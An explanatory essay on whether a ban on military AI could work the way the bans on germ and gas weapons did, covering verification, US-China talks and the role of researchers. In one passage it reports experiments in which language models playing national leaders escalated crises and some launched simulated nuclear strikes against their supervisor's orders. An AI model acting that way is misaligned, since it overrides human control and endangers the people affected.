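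In 1969 American officials could question whether germ weapons had any use. Judging by their budgets and official statements, neither government has that kind of doubt about AI.

There is less evidence on the narrower question of whether armies need AI to choose targets. The Korea Times cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but people steer most of those drones, so the figure is better evidence for the value of cheap aircraft than for the value of autonomy. Jamming may make autonomy more important, because a drone that has lost its radio link can finish the attack only if its software takes over.

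### Is there a substitute?

Nuclear weapons gave Nixon another way to deter a germ attack, but they can't replace AI that sorts intercepted messages or guides a drone whose operator has lost contact. A person can choose targets instead of a program, and this works well when there is time. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles gains little from a machine that decides faster, which helps explain why Biden and Xi could agree in Lima to keep that decision under human control.

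A person is a poor substitute for an automatic gun when a missile is a few seconds from a ship. Navies have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since the 1980s. Whether armies need such speed in most other situations is a matter of judgement. A planned air strike on a headquarters can usually wait for an officer to read the file, but officers who expect the other side to decide faster may not want to wait.

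### Revulsion without a distinctive injury

Gas leaves burns and damaged lungs that doctors recognise and photographers can show. An explosion kills a person in the same way whether or not an AI system chose the target, and the family may never learn whether one did. Public revulsion at the use of AI would therefore often depend on a leak or an investigation.

In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries at the end of 2020, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But a campaign against the weapons commissioned the survey, which predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, during which many Europeans came to see drones as the defenders' best weapon.

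The public alarm over AI in 2026 is mostly about AI escaping everyone's control, including the army's, rather than its use in weapons. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in November warning that people could lose control to machines far more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a ban on artificial superintelligence. This fear might spread to AI weapons, as fear of poison spread from gas to germs, but nobody has shown that it will.

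Liao predicts that fatal AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The catastrophe of the First World War helped bring about the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas. But supporters of a ban on AI in weapons could not count on a catastrophe to win support, because an error in a targeting system can be mistaken for an ordinary mistake of war.

### Thirteen minutes to copy a model

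The Soviet Union's standby plants would have needed months to produce germs in bulk, so foreign intelligence services had some chance of noticing before the weapons were ready.

A trained model can be transferred much faster. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 10¹⁰ bits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, would copy it from a company to a defence ministry in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Officers could use it to propose targets as soon as they had connected it to their data and written instructions.

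Connecting the model to weapons takes longer than copying it, because engineers have to write and test the software and commanders have to learn when to trust it. The copying time can be calculated, but any figure for the rest would be a guess, since armies don't publish how long it takes them. Still, the process has no equivalent of the slow steps in making a biological weapon, such as growing, drying and storing the agent.

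Daley points out that a monitoring system gives no warning if it discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model. He wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging a suspect, and graduated penalties such as suspending access to each other's markets. These measures would help against a secret training run, but they would do nothing about an army quickly reassigning a lawfully trained model to weapons use.

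Fast conversion also changes when a state would cheat. A government that could break the rule within days of a war starting would have little reason to break it earlier, so the rule might look well kept for decades and then fail in wartime. But its rivals could convert just as fast, so none of them would need to cheat in peacetime for fear of being caught unprepared. The BWC promise is supposed to bind in war too, but its history doesn't show whether states would keep a promise that all of them could break so quickly.

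### How many states could break it

The most advanced AI comes from two countries. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Two governments can bargain more easily than twenty, but an army doesn't need the most advanced model to break a rule about choosing targets. It can download a capable model that a developer has published, and the software that lets a small drone recognise a tank is even simpler.

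Companies would also make such a rule harder to keep, because a government would have to bind firms that sell the same product to many customers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats an observation by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI.

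A ban may depend less on there being few capable states than people assume. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues published by NTI, includes a count of countries that others have suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of the 44 suspects, 23 had a programme or probably had one, three only considered it, and 18 probably never did. Most of the 23 gave up before they joined the BWC. That is good evidence that a ban can attract many states able to break it, as long as they have lost interest in the weapon, but states have not lost interest in using AI in weapons.

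### The case that a norm could still form

Some governments have come to treat a weapon as unusable even though they valued it. In March 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". No government has used one in war since 1945, and few leaders now speak of them that way. Trabucco warns in an essay for the Hoover Institution that bans usually collapse once a weapon becomes central to military power. That fits the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm, but it doesn't explain why they have not used the weapons in wars against countries that had none.

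Nuclear weapons are a favourable comparison for such a rule, because their effects are enormous and unmistakable. Landmines were a much more ordinary weapon, and most armies had them when a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined the treaty, but after Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave. This history is evidence both for and against states keeping such a rule, since a norm formed against a common weapon, but states near a dangerous neighbour abandoned it.

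Fear of losing control could be a firmer basis for keeping the rule. In the NTI collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that germs engineered to cause pandemics are useless as weapons because no attacker could keep them away from its own people. Some uses of AI may be similarly hard to control. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

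Both experiments were games that gave the models little reason to treat the stakes as real, and neither used a system that an army had built and tested. But a general who read the results would have a selfish reason to keep a person in charge. Fujimoto and Benz add that a country might reasonably want its enemies' weapons under human control too. A government that fears its own machines doesn't need to inspect anyone else's before restraining itself, which avoids the verification problem.

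A rule that rested only on AI's unreliability would lose support as engineers made AI more reliable. American officials gave up germ weapons when they thought them unpredictable, and nobody in the American programme had the chance to make them more predictable afterwards. Companies, by contrast, are working hard to make AI more reliable, for civilian reasons as much as military ones.

A rule could still be worth having even if some states broke it, since the BWC made the Soviet programme harder to hide and defend. In the NTI collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane propose deterring states from biological weapons through greater openness, better ways to trace attacks and more certain punishment. In another essay, Michelle Bentley wants governments to write the existing taboo into policy.

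A written rule on AI would let an officer recognise an order as illegal and refuse or report it, and would give allies and suppliers a reason to withdraw. Hiding a violation would probably be easier than it was for the Soviet Union, since an army could train its staff openly on the lawful version of the same system.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI. In Washington in September, they announced a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI".

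The agreement is useful evidence because the two countries are determined rivals. In June Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had called China getting ahead his country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His list of possible topics for the talks included dangers to both governments, such as AI agents that nobody can control and non-state groups obtaining cyber and biological weapons (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

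Experts told VOA they expected the channel to cover incidents such as an AI agent breaking into another country's websites or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree when to notify each other.

The September announcements do not mention the weapons that either country is building. They also do not define an AI weapon, limit what anyone may develop or provide for checks. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two governments that fear accidents may cooperate to prevent them while competing to build better weapons, as the superpowers did when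 they set up their hotline in 1963.

Trump and Xi came closer to the subject of weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also thought the race for AI supremacy would continue regardless. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi wants AI to remain under human control but does not mention the military.

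This understanding is broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but much less solid, because only one government has described it in these terms. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The word "major" could exempt a drone that kills one soldier, and "involved" could describe an officer who presses a button once in the morning. Both leaders probably see some advantage in being on record for human control, but it is unknown whether either would give up a weapon for it.

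### Researchers as guardians

In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Since then, researchers and some of the companies that employ them have tried several ways to limit military use of AI.

| Call or limit | What followed |
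|---|---|
| 2015: open letter asks for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons | No treaty by November 2026 |
| 2018: Google employees protest against analysing drone footage for the Pentagon | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in February 2025 |
| Before 2024: OpenAI's rules forbid "military and warfare" uses | OpenAI removed the phrase in January 2024 and later worked for the Pentagon |
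| February 2026: Anthropic refuses to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth called it a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon |

Most of the limits researchers and companies won were voluntary, and some lasted only until a company's managers changed their minds. When Google left the drone project, other contractors took over the work. OpenAI said its agreement with the Pentagon also kept people responsible for the use of force, so Anthropic's refusal may have influenced what a competitor felt able to sign. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain label.

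The table covers only what has happened so far, and AI researchers may not keep failing. Biologists also had little success until Nixon's review. But Meselson and his colleagues were pushing officials who already doubted that germ weapons were worth having, whereas AI researchers are asking governments to give up something they want. Many of these researchers also work for companies that want military contracts.

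Fujimoto and Benz argue for a different role, in which AI researchers help design the methods for verifying a future agreement. Their model is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Pugwash also held a meeting on chemical and biological warfare in 1959, ten years before Nixon's decision. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting compute only for military systems, on the untested hypothesis that more compute increases the danger more predictably in those systems than in general-purpose AI. They concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and recommend that countries start by being more open about their military research.

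Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as an example of scientists preparing for a treaty. The group developed ways to detect nuclear tests before governments had agreed on a complete ban. The work took two decades. He thinks an equivalent group for AI would have to work in short cycles and keep revising its methods.

### What secrecy would do to this safeguard

Scientists can object only to work they know about, and Biopreparat hid the purpose of its institutes from many of its employees. Fujimoto and Benz work at an American government laboratory, though they write in a personal capacity about unclassified matters.

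The engineers who trained a model would find it hard to detect a secret programme that used it. Once a defence ministry runs its own copy on a classified network, they may not know whether it is scheduling repairs or listing people to kill. Colleagues with the clearance to find out may go to prison if they talk. The work also goes unpublished, so readers elsewhere have no chance to notice an odd result.

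Such a programme might also have fewer insiders. The Soviet Union needed thousands of people to grow and test germs, any of whom might have defected. A small team could adapt a general-purpose model to choose targets, and the team could be smaller still if AI does more of the programming. This is a judgement, since nobody has counted the people in a secret programme of this kind.

Some insiders do talk. The +972 report on Lavender, the Israeli targeting database, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They spoke anonymously to a magazine that was free to print most of what they said. A Chinese or Russian officer would have a much harder time finding such a magazine, so a norm that depends on insiders would be easier to enforce against democracies than against the governments they most distrust. American generals would probably raise this objection first.
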